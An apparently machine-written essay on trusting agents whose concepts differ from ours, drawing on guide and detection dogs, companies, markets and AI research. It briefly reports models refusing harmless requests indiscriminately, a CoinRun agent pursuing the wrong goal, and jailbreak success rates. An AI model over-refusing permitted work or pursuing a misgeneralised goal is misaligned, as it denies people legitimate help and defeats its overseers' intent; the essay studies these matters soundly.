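# Trusting agents whose inner concepts differ from ours: animals, institutions, software and AI

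## Concepts, reliance and trust

Guide dogs, companies, markets and computer programs all determine outcomes that matter to people. The people who depend on them mostly do not categorize the world as these agents do, and never look inside to check how they do. Some people in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, find this encouraging. If a dog can lead a blind person across a road without thinking in human terms, an advanced AI system might do important work in the same way. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) even proposes that soldiers and doctors treat such systems as handlers treat dogs. Whether the older cases support that hope depends on why they worked, which is easy to get wrong without clear definitions of "concept", "trust" and "safe".

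At a kerb the handler and the dog do different jobs. According to *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the American guide dog school The Seeing Eye, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn into the crossing or run the light, and it stays put if stepping out would be dangerous, even when told to go. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. The dog cannot read the traffic lights, according to *Guide Dogs & Navigation*, by the Canadian school BC and Alberta Guide Dogs, and it has no idea of right of way. Tufts Your Dog's *Dear Doctor* gives the example of a quiet hybrid car that the handler cannot hear. The dog refuses because a car is coming, whether or not the driver is breaking the law.

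### What an inner concept is

An agent's inner concepts (called internal representations in the technical literature) are the ways it groups things and situations, so far as the grouping guides what it does. An agent reveals its concepts by what it treats alike. A guide dog's handler who knows the law distinguishes an ambulance passing a red light from a reckless driver doing the same, while the dog presumably treats both as cars about to cross its path. The definition doesn't require words or consciousness, so it can apply to software as well as to animals.

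Cognitive scientists use the odd-one-out task to test how people group things. They show three pictures and ask which does not belong. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) report that they and their colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the task to people and to vision models, which are AI systems that process images. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. Such a model represents each image as a point in a space of many dimensions, where similar images are close together. The models that pick the cat place the fox and the starfish closer to each other than either is to the cat.

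Other models have concepts closer to people's. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects. They reduced the judgements to 66 dimensions for people, for a language model and for a model that handles both text and images. Many of the models' dimensions had a plain meaning, such as "animal-related", and the models' representations aligned strongly with the human ones. Concepts can therefore differ by degrees, so a general verdict that AI does or does not think like us is of little use.

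Two agents can agree on every case so far and still disagree on new ones. Suppose a handler and a guide dog have only ever met kerbs with a raised edge. The handler's concept is "where the pavement meets the traffic" and the dog's is "a step down", so they stop together at every corner in town. Then the council lowers one corner until it is level with the road. The handler expects to stop there, but the dog walks on. Formally, a concept is a function that gives 1 to whatever falls in the group and 0 to everything else. Two such functions can match on every case so far and differ on the rest. If *n* cases remain, there are 2ⁿ ways to classify them that fit the same record, and only one agrees with the handler throughout. With ten new cases, that is one in 1,024. Real learners do not pick among these at random. Their make-up and training favour some groupings over others, which is why agreement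 often does carry over to new cases, but the record alone is not enough to establish whether it will.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained by trial and error on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from the left of the screen, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In training the coin always lay at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" called for the same moves on every level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It was as skilled at the game as before, but it had learned a different category of success from the one intended. This is called a generalisation failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins scattered over just the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. This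 remedy was easy to find because the experimenters knew exactly what they had held fixed in training, and working that out is usually the hard part outside a toy game.

### Concepts, opacity and goals

Discussions of AI often conflate three worries: that a system has strange concepts, that nobody can see inside it, and that it has the wrong goals. A system can have any one of these problems without the others.

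An agent is opaque when the people relying on it cannot read its inner workings. Colleagues are opaque in this sense. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point out that each of us has around 100 billion neurons that no one else can inspect, and that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often plausible stories made up afterwards. Yet colleagues share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body, so a colleague asked to clear the table before a meeting will understand that the table itself should stay.

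A junk-mail filter might have a single rule: "discard any message containing the word *prize*". Anyone can easily understand the rule, and the filter has no purpose except its owner's. Yet it treats an invitation to a school prize-giving the same way as a lottery fraud.

An agent can differ from us only in its goals. A short program that plays noughts and crosses to win is one example. Its owner can follow every line of the code, and "three in a row" picks out the same positions for both players, but the program is designed to beat the person at the keyboard. Enemies in war also have opposing goals, though they can't inspect each other's minds either. Soldiers who raise a white flag rely on the enemy to recognise a surrender, so they depend on a concept they share with the people they were just fighting.

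*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a similar separation using a model from economics, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal, such as an owner, shareholder or user. On that account, an AI system can go wrong because its objectives are badly specified or because the principal knows less than the agent does. These two factors vary independently, as does who the principals are. The model does not treat concepts as a separate factor, but a difference in concepts can cause failures through either of the first two. An instruction that is good in the principal's terms may pick out something else in the agent's, and a principal who does not know how the agent classifies things lacks the information that would reveal the mismatch. CoinRun is a case where goals and concepts are hard to separate, because one can describe the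 agent as having either the wrong goal or the wrong concept of finishing.

Talking with an agent can make it harder to notice that its concepts differ from ours. *Alignment Games* (2026), which deals with people and AI systems working together, notes that shared language can hide conflicting interpretations. No handler assumes that a dog means the same thing by "forward" as the handler does, but people almost automatically make that assumption about a system that answers in fluent English.

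### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on alarm clocks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that when a clock fails, the sleeper may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. The example follows Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which shaped most later philosophy of trust. Baier's own example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will, so it can be betrayed "or at least let down". According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, most later writers have ignored the milder possibility of being let down.

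Reliance and trust often occur together. But Baier notes that customers may have to keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food there. They can rely on the new security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit long after they have stopped trusting anybody.

Philosophers dispute whether trust requires assuming good will. People seem to trust strangers without assuming any, and some philosophers replace good will with a commitment or a moral obligation. Risk-assessment views, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, add no such requirement and count any reliance at low risk as trust. Most of the other views fit a broad definition of trust as reliance that also credits the other party with good will, honesty or commitment. Distinguishing trust from plain reliance is useful in practice because reliance can rest on a pattern of past behaviour, while trust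 rests on a view about motives, which are supposed to guide behaviour even in situations that nobody foresaw.

Two of Baier's examples show how much trust depends on shared concepts. In the first, a parent sends a child to post an important letter, but the mailbox is sealed, as mailboxes in Washington were on Inauguration Day. The parent trusts the child to do the sensible thing and bring the letter home. In the second, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. The babysitter means well but misunderstands what babysitting includes. Baier still calls this untrustworthy, since normal people pick up the cues about what has been put in their care.

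Psychologists have found something like the philosophers' distinction in ordinary usage. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe asking participants to place 62 words on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity and trust in it as a person. They expected two clusters but found four: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, which is close to what philosophers call reliance, and the last two make up moral trust. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 words into groups of their own choosing, and a fifth cluster, benevolence, appeared on the moral side. These finer divisions are less secure than the broad one between performance and moral trust. When people rate an actual robot or person, their scores on the different clusters tend to rise and fall together, and statistical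 analysis typically finds only two factors. The broad division is also the one that matters for comparing dogs with software.

A guide dog can receive performance trust, but opinion is divided on whether it can receive moral trust. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Katherine Hawley reports that philosophers usually think it is always a mistake to trust a tent, a trout or a turkey, though one may rely on them, and Hawley speaks of relying on a pet dog. *Trust*, an essay from Rivier University, lists a blind person's dependence on a seeing-eye dog as trust without discussion. Handlers speak of their dogs' devotion, which looks like benevolence. But "sincere" and "has integrity", two items on Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, seem out of place for a dog, because it makes no promises it could break.

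Companies make promises and sign them. Baier's 1986 account included firms and nations among the trusted, though Baier later doubted that an account built on good will could cover organisations. Hawley holds that for groups we lose little by dropping the distinction between trust and reliance and asking only whether they are reliable. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that groups have commitments, and that this is enough for trust. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that companies are services which people mistake for friends, and that what we call trust in them is confidence in the laws and technologies that keep them predictable. Bennett seems right that a company can break its word, which an object such as a tent cannot do. But that does not show that a company's word keeps customers safe, and Schneier's point stands whether Hawley or Bennett is right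 about the philosophy.

A market cannot make promises. Its traders may be honest or dishonest, but nobody has promised that there will be bread at a tolerable price next week, so if there is none, the market has betrayed no one. People can only expect it to perform. The same is true of an ordinary program, except that its makers can be at fault. Malle and Ullman allow for this with a "Does Not Fit" box beside each item on the questionnaire, and people tick it more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. They suggest that the moral items may also be appropriate for a robot that can talk. Wood argues that an opaque AI system could earn three of the original four kinds of trust (capable, reliable and, with some awkwardness, ethical) through testing alone. But testing would provide evidence only of performance, including the restraint that Wood counts as ethical.

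### How an AI model gets its concepts

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave the piece that actually follows a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce outputs that score well with people or an automatic grader. Programmers do not specify what counts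 as a lie or a danger; the model forms groupings because they help to lower the error or raise the score. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) found that activity inside several models differed between texts that people find trustworthy and texts that they do not, although no one had taught the models that distinction. Fine-tuning sharpened this pattern without rebuilding it. The models may still classify texts unlike those in the study differently from how a person would.

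Since training produces a model's concepts, more training can change them. The DeepMind team fitted a small add-on to a vision model using human odd-one-out judgements, used the adjusted model to generate millions of human-like judgements about a million images, and trained other models on those judgements. Lampinen and Greff report that these models agreed with people much more often, and also got better at learning a new category from a single picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image. So shared concepts can make a model more reliable, at least in vision. The guide dog example suggests that an agent can sometimes be reliable without them.

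### When reliance is safe

No reliance is free of risk, so "safe" has to mean something weaker than "never fails". A workable definition is that reliance is safe when the expected loss is acceptable and no unacceptable worst case is a real possibility. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability: *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … The second condition is needed because the expected loss can be acceptable even when one possible loss is catastrophic. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £10 million both have an expected loss of £10, but a household can absorb a £1,000 loss and would be ruined by a £10 million one.

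Crossing a road can pass this test even though the worst case is death, since pedestrians, sighted or blind, accept a small chance of that every day. *Intelligent Guide Robots for People who are Blind or have Low Vision* describes how instructors prepare blind students for crossings where silence does not mean the road is clear, for instance because a student needs seven seconds to cross but cannot hear a car until it is less than seven seconds away. The students learn to estimate the risk and then decide whether to take it. Whether a worst case is acceptable depends on who bears it, whether they agreed to it, and whether anyone is left to recover afterwards. A fatal accident at a crossing is terrible, but it directly harms only the few people involved. An arrangement in which one failure could kill a large part of a population would fail the test, however low the average harm.

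An agent is also safe in this sense only for a particular task and setting. Hawley relies on the dog to behave in public but not to stay off the furniture. The guide dog school Pilot Dogs warns in *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) that a dog which has worked only in the quiet countryside may be "rusty" with traffic when its handler moves to a city. The probabilities in the sum usually come from past performance, and performance on country lanes doesn't reliably predict performance at a city junction. In the CoinRun agent's training levels, every route to the end of the level ran into the coin, so an estimate based on those levels would have put the agent's chance of missing the coin close to zero.

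## The argument that safe reliance does not need shared concepts

The guide dog that stops for a car without understanding traffic law is a typical starting point for the reliance argument, which goes from familiar agents to AI in five steps:

1. People rely safely on animals, companies, markets and software.
2. The inner concepts of these agents differ from human ones, or nobody inspects them.
3. So safe reliance does not require shared or inspected concepts.
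4. Advanced AI resembles these agents in whatever made them safe.
5. So people can rely safely on advanced AI as well.

One case of safe reliance without shared or inspected concepts is enough to prove step 3, because something is necessary for safety only if every safe case has it. A guide dog team is such a case. The dog has no concept of right of way and the handler cannot inspect the dog's concepts, yet they cross roads together safely for years. Step 3 would therefore hold even if every company were dishonest and every program unreliable.

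The one case does have to involve an agent that doesn't share our concepts and whose reasoning we can't inspect. Colleagues can't inspect each other's reasoning, but they share most of their concepts. The one-line junk-mail filter sorts mail in a way that is foreign to us, but by a rule its owner can read. The dog meets both conditions. Several arguments for relying on AI use cases like the colleagues, so they support that reliance less than they seem to.

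Step 3 also establishes very little. A few people have fallen from aircraft without a parachute and lived because trees or deep snow broke the fall. A parachute is therefore not necessary for survival, but nobody should jump without one unless they are sure something else will break the fall. To be similarly sure about AI, we would need to know what kept people safe with dogs, companies, markets and software, and then find the same thing in AI. That is step 4, and the argument depends almost entirely on it.

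### Handlers, oxen and logbooks

Wood, who wants soldiers and doctors to act as handlers of AI systems, comes closest to making the whole argument. The word "user" suggests a tool that does the same thing every time, whereas a dog handler expects the dog to act on its own and sometimes against orders. The handler needs familiarity, a feel for when the dog is about to misbehave, more than a theory of how it thinks. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

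Wood therefore recommends that handlers be present while engineers train the system, learn what data goes into it, and try to trick or break it. A buyer can't expect a trained dog to obey a stranger, and Wood thinks the same is true of an AI system bought ready-made. In the field, the handler decides when to let the system act and takes responsibility for what it does. The proposal assumes that a military system is already predictable enough to satisfy the laws of war. Wood is therefore making the fairly modest claim that a skilled handler can make an opaque system usable if it already behaves reasonably well.

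Familiarity may be the weak point of this argument. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not come with predictability, that owners do not always predict their pets well, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. If a handler's confidence can grow faster than their ability to predict, that confidence is poor evidence of safety. Wood also accepts that no amount of familiarity lets a handler predict how a system will behave somewhere new.

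Wood acknowledges that dogs and machines differ in several ways. Armed forces may network their AI systems, so one error can spread across many weapons at once, while a dog's error does not spread to other dogs. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because animals make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems make them because of programming errors, enemy jamming or poisoned training data. A dog's mistake is usually isolated, but a mistake by an AI system may indicate a fault throughout the system. It is also unclear how an AI system could be sincere in the way a dog can. Soldiers could even become too attached to machines, and Wood repeats the story of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

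Wood treats these differences as adjustments to make within the handler model. But two of them, how far a failure spreads and whether anyone sees it coming, plausibly help explain why dogs are safe to work with. If so, they count directly against step 4.

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, uses animals for a different purpose in the book *The New Breed* (2021). Darling objects to the habit of comparing robots with people, which makes every new machine look like a replacement for somebody. In *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, Darling points out to Kozlov that people took animals as partners because the animals' skills were so unlike ours. A farmer, for example, keeps an ox because it can do what the farmer can't. On this view, a foreign kind of intelligence is an advantage, and the danger is "humans exploiting humans", for instance when a company uses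 a lovable robot to manipulate the robot's owner.

That worry shows that predictable behaviour is not always enough. A companion robot could do exactly what its maker expects and still be bad for the person who lives with it. Darling's examples are also mostly machines with narrow jobs, such as robot vacuum cleaners and underwater vehicles, so they support a much weaker claim than step 5.

Darling also draws on old rules about oxen to argue that owners should answer for their robots. In *The New Breed*, a review essay that shares the book's title, Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023) find her comparison of robots with animals compelling, but they ask whether an approach that draws on humanity's often flawed history with animals will lead to a desirable result. They also ask whether her emphasis on context slides into relativism, and they would like more from outside the Western tradition,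 such as Māori ideas about rivers. Their most useful point for the reliance argument, which they take from the book, is that working animals changed societies in ways that nobody planned. Messenger pigeons helped human activity to spread across the globe, and marriage law still has echoes of laws about owning cattle. No single pigeon was a threat to anyone, so people could not have predicted the effects of the whole practice by checking that each animal was safe.

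In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) describes a long-running software agent built around a language model and takes the "bounded autonomy of trained working animals" as one of its patterns. Yet Brady holds that nobody can trust an agent whose decisions they cannot inspect. This conflicts with Wood's view less than it seems to, because what the operator inspects is a record of conduct. Springdrift keeps a permanent log of every call to the language model, every use of a tool and every safety decision, from which the operator can reconstruct what happened. The language model's own concepts stay as hidden as a dog's would be from a handler who kept detailed notes on its behaviour. Brady also acknowledges that the evidence is slight, since it comes from one agent and one operator over 23 days.

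### Arguments from opacity

Other defences of AI start from how little people understand the things they already depend on. One reply in online debates about AI risk is that nobody can trace every step inside a storm, a jet engine or another person's brain, yet passengers still board planes. Engineers cannot steer burning gas once they have lit it, but they can design a rocket so that the gas burns as they want. Developers can likewise shape a model through its training data. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that control requires reading every step of a process, but it is weaker as evidence about safety. Airlines cancel flights in bad weather, and a storm has no aims. Other people do have aims, but most of these are ordinary, and the few people with terrible aims seldom have the power to carry them out.

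Stephen Downes makes this point about people in *Why humans can't trust humans*, a parody of *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, which Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation. According to the original essay, trust rests on predictability and shared norms, and AI offers neither because nobody can find the reason for a decision among trillions of parameters. Downes replaces "AI" with "humans", and most of the essay still makes sense. Nobody can look into a driver's brain to find out why the driver swerved, and the driver's own account may be a rationalisation. The essay's requirement that a person be able to approve or interrupt the machine's decisions also applies to humans. Downes glosses it as "checks and balances", and people use such safeguards when they rely on each other.

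The substitution fails in one place. The original essay says that shared experience makes humans largely predictable to one another, and that this does not extend to AI. In Downes's version it "doesn't extend to other humans", which is hard to make sense of. So the parody is effective against the complaint about opacity but does not address the point about shared concepts.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make the serious version of the same argument. They suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may decide on an applicant in a few seconds, partly on clothes and grooming, and then give respectable reasons. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises before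 attacking it: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if it is, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situation.

The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for the reliance argument, because both of Hill's premises concern what outsiders can see of a decision. A loan officer and an applicant share a language and a rough idea of what a debt is, and the applicant can often complain to somebody. An algorithm that was just as transparent might offer the applicant none of these things.

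Medicine provides cases of reliance on things that have no mind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Relying on explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. When causes are only partly understood, careful tests of results are a better guide than a good explanation, and this should be as true for diagnostic programs as it is for drugs.

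But doctors rely on a particular drug for a particular condition, at doses that researchers have tried on patients, and the tablets stay the same after approval. The equivalent for AI would be to use each system only for tasks on which somebody has measured its accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, reaches a similar conclusion, finding a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. General-purpose AI agents are hard to restrict in this way, since their appeal is that people can give them tasks nobody has tested.

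### The case for aligning concepts first

The opposing view is that an AI system cannot serve people's values until it grasps the concepts in which they hold them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give it a precise form. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an observer watches what someone does and works backwards to what that person wants. If *R* is a guess about what the person values and *ζ* is the path they took, Bayes' rule gives

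P(*R* | *ζ*) = P(*ζ* | *R*) P(*R*) / P(*ζ*).

A guess about a person's values is rated highly if someone with those values would probably have taken the path that the person took. The standard method estimates this probability by assuming that the person plans with a correct picture of their surroundings.

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to the family bakery than to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some of them are unlocked, so she could walk straight through, but she doesn't know this. To her a building is an obstacle, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked doors will conclude that she prefers the fast-food place.

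The remedy is to infer two things together, what Alice values and how she sees the town. With *T̃* for her simplified picture of what leads where, the observer calculates

P(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) = P(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*) / P(*ζ*).

The joint method can now compare two explanations, that she likes fast food and that she likes the bakery but thinks she can't reach it. The experimenters tried both methods on simulated walkers in three small mazes. In the hard case, the walker preferred one goal but had not noticed some shortcuts, and without them could reach that goal in only one of the three mazes. The joint method gave the right answer in this case, and the standard method gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% judged the hard case correctly and 98% or 99% judged each of the others correctly. People's answers correlated more closely with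 the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), though these figures are rough because there were only four scenarios.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the mistake can cost:

cost ≤ *γR*ₘₐₓ / (1 − *γ*)² × *D*.

Here *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, *D* measures the greatest mismatch between the real surroundings and the person's picture of them, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The factor *γ*/(1 − *γ*)² is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when *γ* is 0.99, so even a small conceptual mismatch could lead to a large loss of reward for an agent that plans far ahead. The experiments test a much simpler case, in which the researchers chose the one feature that people might overlook and built it into the program. They acknowledge that real settings have countless such features.

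The successful observer in this example does not share Alice's concepts. It knows that the doors are unlocked and that she doesn't know this. Its job is to work out what she wants, so it needs an accurate model of how she sees the town, which an agent with very foreign concepts might also have. A guide dog doesn't have to work out what its handler wants in this way, because the handler chooses the route and the dog applies a category that its trainers drilled into it. This seems to be the real limit of the comparison with dogs, since misreading human concepts matters more as people stop giving AI systems fixed tasks and start expecting them to work out what people would want.

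Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, go further and argue that shared concepts must come before any attempt to align values. They cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because, on their account, it had no concept of someone crossing away from a crosswalk. They also mention young children, who believe that a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and a child may therefore find it hard to agree on a fair share of juice, but families get by without that agreement, largely because the adult decides how much to pour.

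*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) is a more recent statement of the view and is more careful about its scope. It holds that "value alignment stands upon state-representation alignment", meaning that people and AI need compatible ways of representing a situation before either can judge an output good or bad. It presents this as a claim about the order in which to do the work, and accepts that current training methods work where such compatibility already exists.

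### Do shared concepts make AI safer?

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) found that models with more human-like representations needed less feedback to learn human values and took fewer harmful actions while learning. But *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found that vision models whose representations were either very similar or very dissimilar to those of humans learned better from a few examples than models in between.

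The strongest evidence for the rival view, that safe reliance does need shared concepts, comes from Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They examined how 23 language models represent everyday acts that people had judged morally. In 18 of the models, the average internal patterns for "care" and "harm" pointed in broadly the same direction, although opposites should point in different directions. They then trained four models on the same 251,334 human judgements, using two methods. One rewarded the right verdict over the wrong one. The other adjusted the models' internal representations instead of their answers, so that acts people judge alike lay close together.

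Training on verdicts taught the models to give the right verdicts but barely changed their internal categories. It also made them easier to jailbreak, or trick with a disguised request. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 26.2% to 37.6%. Rearranging the categories cut it to 14.7%. Most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers scrambled which judgement went with which act, so the content of the human categories mattered. After this rearrangement, the Qwen models also refused more harmless requests.

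These results show that human-like concepts can help, but not that they are necessary. Another of the four models, gpt-oss-20b, began with moral categories about as different from people's as the other models' were, yet only 3.3% of the same attacks succeeded against it. This was partly because it refused requests indiscriminately, including harmless ones.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give another example of good behaviour without shared concepts. They tested four image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a container ship. Sixty people then chose between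 the two labels. Each classifier's label matched a given person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it about 86% of the time.

The experiment's design guaranteed the 50% average, because on every picture exactly one of the two classifiers had to agree with the person. The experimenters did find that none of the four classifiers was reliably the one that agreed. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. So a system can pass a demanding test of stability and still draw its boundaries in different places from people. This slightly supports step 3, but it is also a reason for caution, because the original test did not reveal the difference.

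### From analogy to test

Some critics reject all of these comparisons. They argue that analogies prove nothing about AI and that writers choose them for the impression they leave. Someone who wants to alarm an audience compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming at first but grows up and attacks its keeper. Comparing it to raising a golden retriever puppy leaves the opposite impression. Neither comparison shows which animal AI resembles, so the critics prefer detailed arguments about how AI systems work.

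The critics are right about pictures, but the two animals differ in ways that anyone can name. An adult chimpanzee is much stronger than its keeper, and its ancestors were not bred to live with people. Naming such features turns the analogy into a claim about AI that evidence can support or undermine. We can ask whether the system can overpower the people in charge of it, and whether anything like breeding has made it easy to live with. The detailed arguments that the critics want also need a list of features to look for, and familiar cases are a good place to find one.

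Four features are the main possible explanations for why the familiar cases were safe. Limited power restricts the damage an agent can do before somebody stops it. Repeated interaction lets people learn where an agent fails, and leave it if it fails too often. Legal accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to answer for the harm. Selection over generations, through breeding or competition, removes badly behaved variants before most people depend on them.

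We can test whether one of these safeguards matters in a given case by imagining the agent without it, with everything else unchanged, including the foreign concepts, and asking whether relying on the agent would still be safe. If doctors knew as little as they do now about how lithium works, but had no trials, agreed dose or blood tests to guide them, taking it would be reckless, because a helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one. So the trials and monitoring kept patients safe, rather than knowledge of the mechanism.

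The test can mislead when either of two safeguards is enough on its own. A climber on two ropes stays safe if one is removed, but that doesn't show that ropes are unimportant. In such cases, the test must remove both safeguards to be informative. If removing a safeguard does make a familiar case unsafe, step 4 holds only if AI has that safeguard too, or something else that serves the same purpose.

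## Working dogs and the categories they learn

Detection dogs search by smell for explosives, drugs, missing people and other targets. They are a better test of steps 1 and 2 than guide dogs. It is hard to establish what a guide dog counts as a kerb, but researchers can control what a detection dog smells in training, change one thing, and see whether the dog still gives its alert, the trained response that signals a find (often sitting and staring at the source).

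### How dogs group smells

No trainer can show a dog every version of what it will have to find. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, a research review by Moser, Bizo and Brown (2019), describes two abilities that the work requires. Generalisation means responding to a new smell as if it were the trained one, and discrimination means treating it as something else. A dog trained on pure cocaine needs to generalise enough to find street cocaine, which contains impurities, but not so much that it alerts to snapdragons, which give off the same main odour compound.

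Psychologists draw this balance as a curve. They arrange smells by their distance *d* from the trained smell and plot how often the animal responds. The result is usually close to a bell shape, so the response to a new smell, as a fraction of the response to the trained one, is roughly

e^(−*d*²/2*w*²),

where *w* is the width of the bell. At a distance of 2, a dog with a width of 1 would respond about 14% as often as to the trained smell, and a dog with a width of 2 about 61% as often. Experiments on other species suggest that long practice on a single sample narrows the curve, while practice on several samples widens it. Teaching an animal to ignore a similar smell can also push the peak away from that smell, sometimes so far that the animal responds less to the target itself. A trainer who is trying to get rid of false alerts can therefore cause misses.

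Most real targets are mixtures, which complicates this picture. A dog may perceive the ingredients separately (elemental processing) or perceive the mixture as a new whole (configural processing), as people see orange rather than red and yellow. Configural processing can stop a dog from recognising a familiar ingredient when it is mixed with unfamiliar ones. Dogs process mixtures in both ways, depending on the ingredients, how many there are, and how the dogs learned. In one experiment that Moser and colleagues describe, 15 dogs learned the smell of a pure chemical found in many home-made explosives. When tested on more realistic forms of it, they chose correctly only 67% to 73% of the time.

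A handler calls a substance an explosive because it can explode. The dog knows nothing about explosions and relies on smell alone, so its category matches the handler's only to the extent that explosives have the smells it has learned and harmless substances don't.

### The bag in the field

An agency sent two certified dogs to a suspicious bag left in an open field. Neither dog alerted, although the bag contained 13 kg of a fertiliser-based explosive, a type that the agency's dogs practised on regularly. Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, describe how the agency then tested all seven of its dog teams in a single day.

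There were three likely explanations. The dogs may not have been used to searching a lone bag in a field, this batch may have smelled different from the practice sample, or the quantity may have been unfamiliar. Safety rules and policy had largely limited the agency to practising with 30 g, about the weight of a slice of bread.

For the first experiment, the agency set out four bags, far enough apart that each team searched one at a time. One held the 13 kg, two held only newspaper, and the fourth held newspaper and 30 g of the usual practice sample. The handlers did not know what each bag held. All seven dogs alerted to the practice sample, so they were able to work in that field. Only two alerted to the 13 kg, and both had also alerted to at least one bag of newspaper, so they may have been guessing. The other five walked away from the 13 kg as calmly as from the newspaper.

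To test whether the dogs had missed the 13 kg because the batch was unfamiliar or because the quantity was large, the experimenters put 30 g of it in one of five boxes. Three of the other boxes contained everyday smells and one was empty. Each dog had two attempts. Together they found the new material in 10 of 14 attempts, compared with 14 of 14 for the practice sample. The unfamiliar batch may have been harder to recognise, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the dogs could still recognise a small amount of the material they had just missed in the larger quantity.

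In the last experiment, the agency trained the dogs on that 30 g until each had found it three times in a row, which a dog choosing boxes at random would do less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). The dogs then had to choose among three bags, one of which held the 13 kg. The batch was now familiar, and the main change was the amount. Three of the seven dogs found it on the first attempt, when random choice would have produced two or three. The handlers rewarded the dogs that were right and led the others back to the correct bag. Five dogs found it on the second attempt and six on the third.

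The 13 kg sample was 433 times the size of the practice one. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which dogs coped unaided with only about a tenfold change in concentration. People, too, sometimes mistake a smell for a different one when it is a hundred times stronger. Most of these dogs probably perceived the larger sample as a new smell and ignored it, as they had learned to ignore other new smells.

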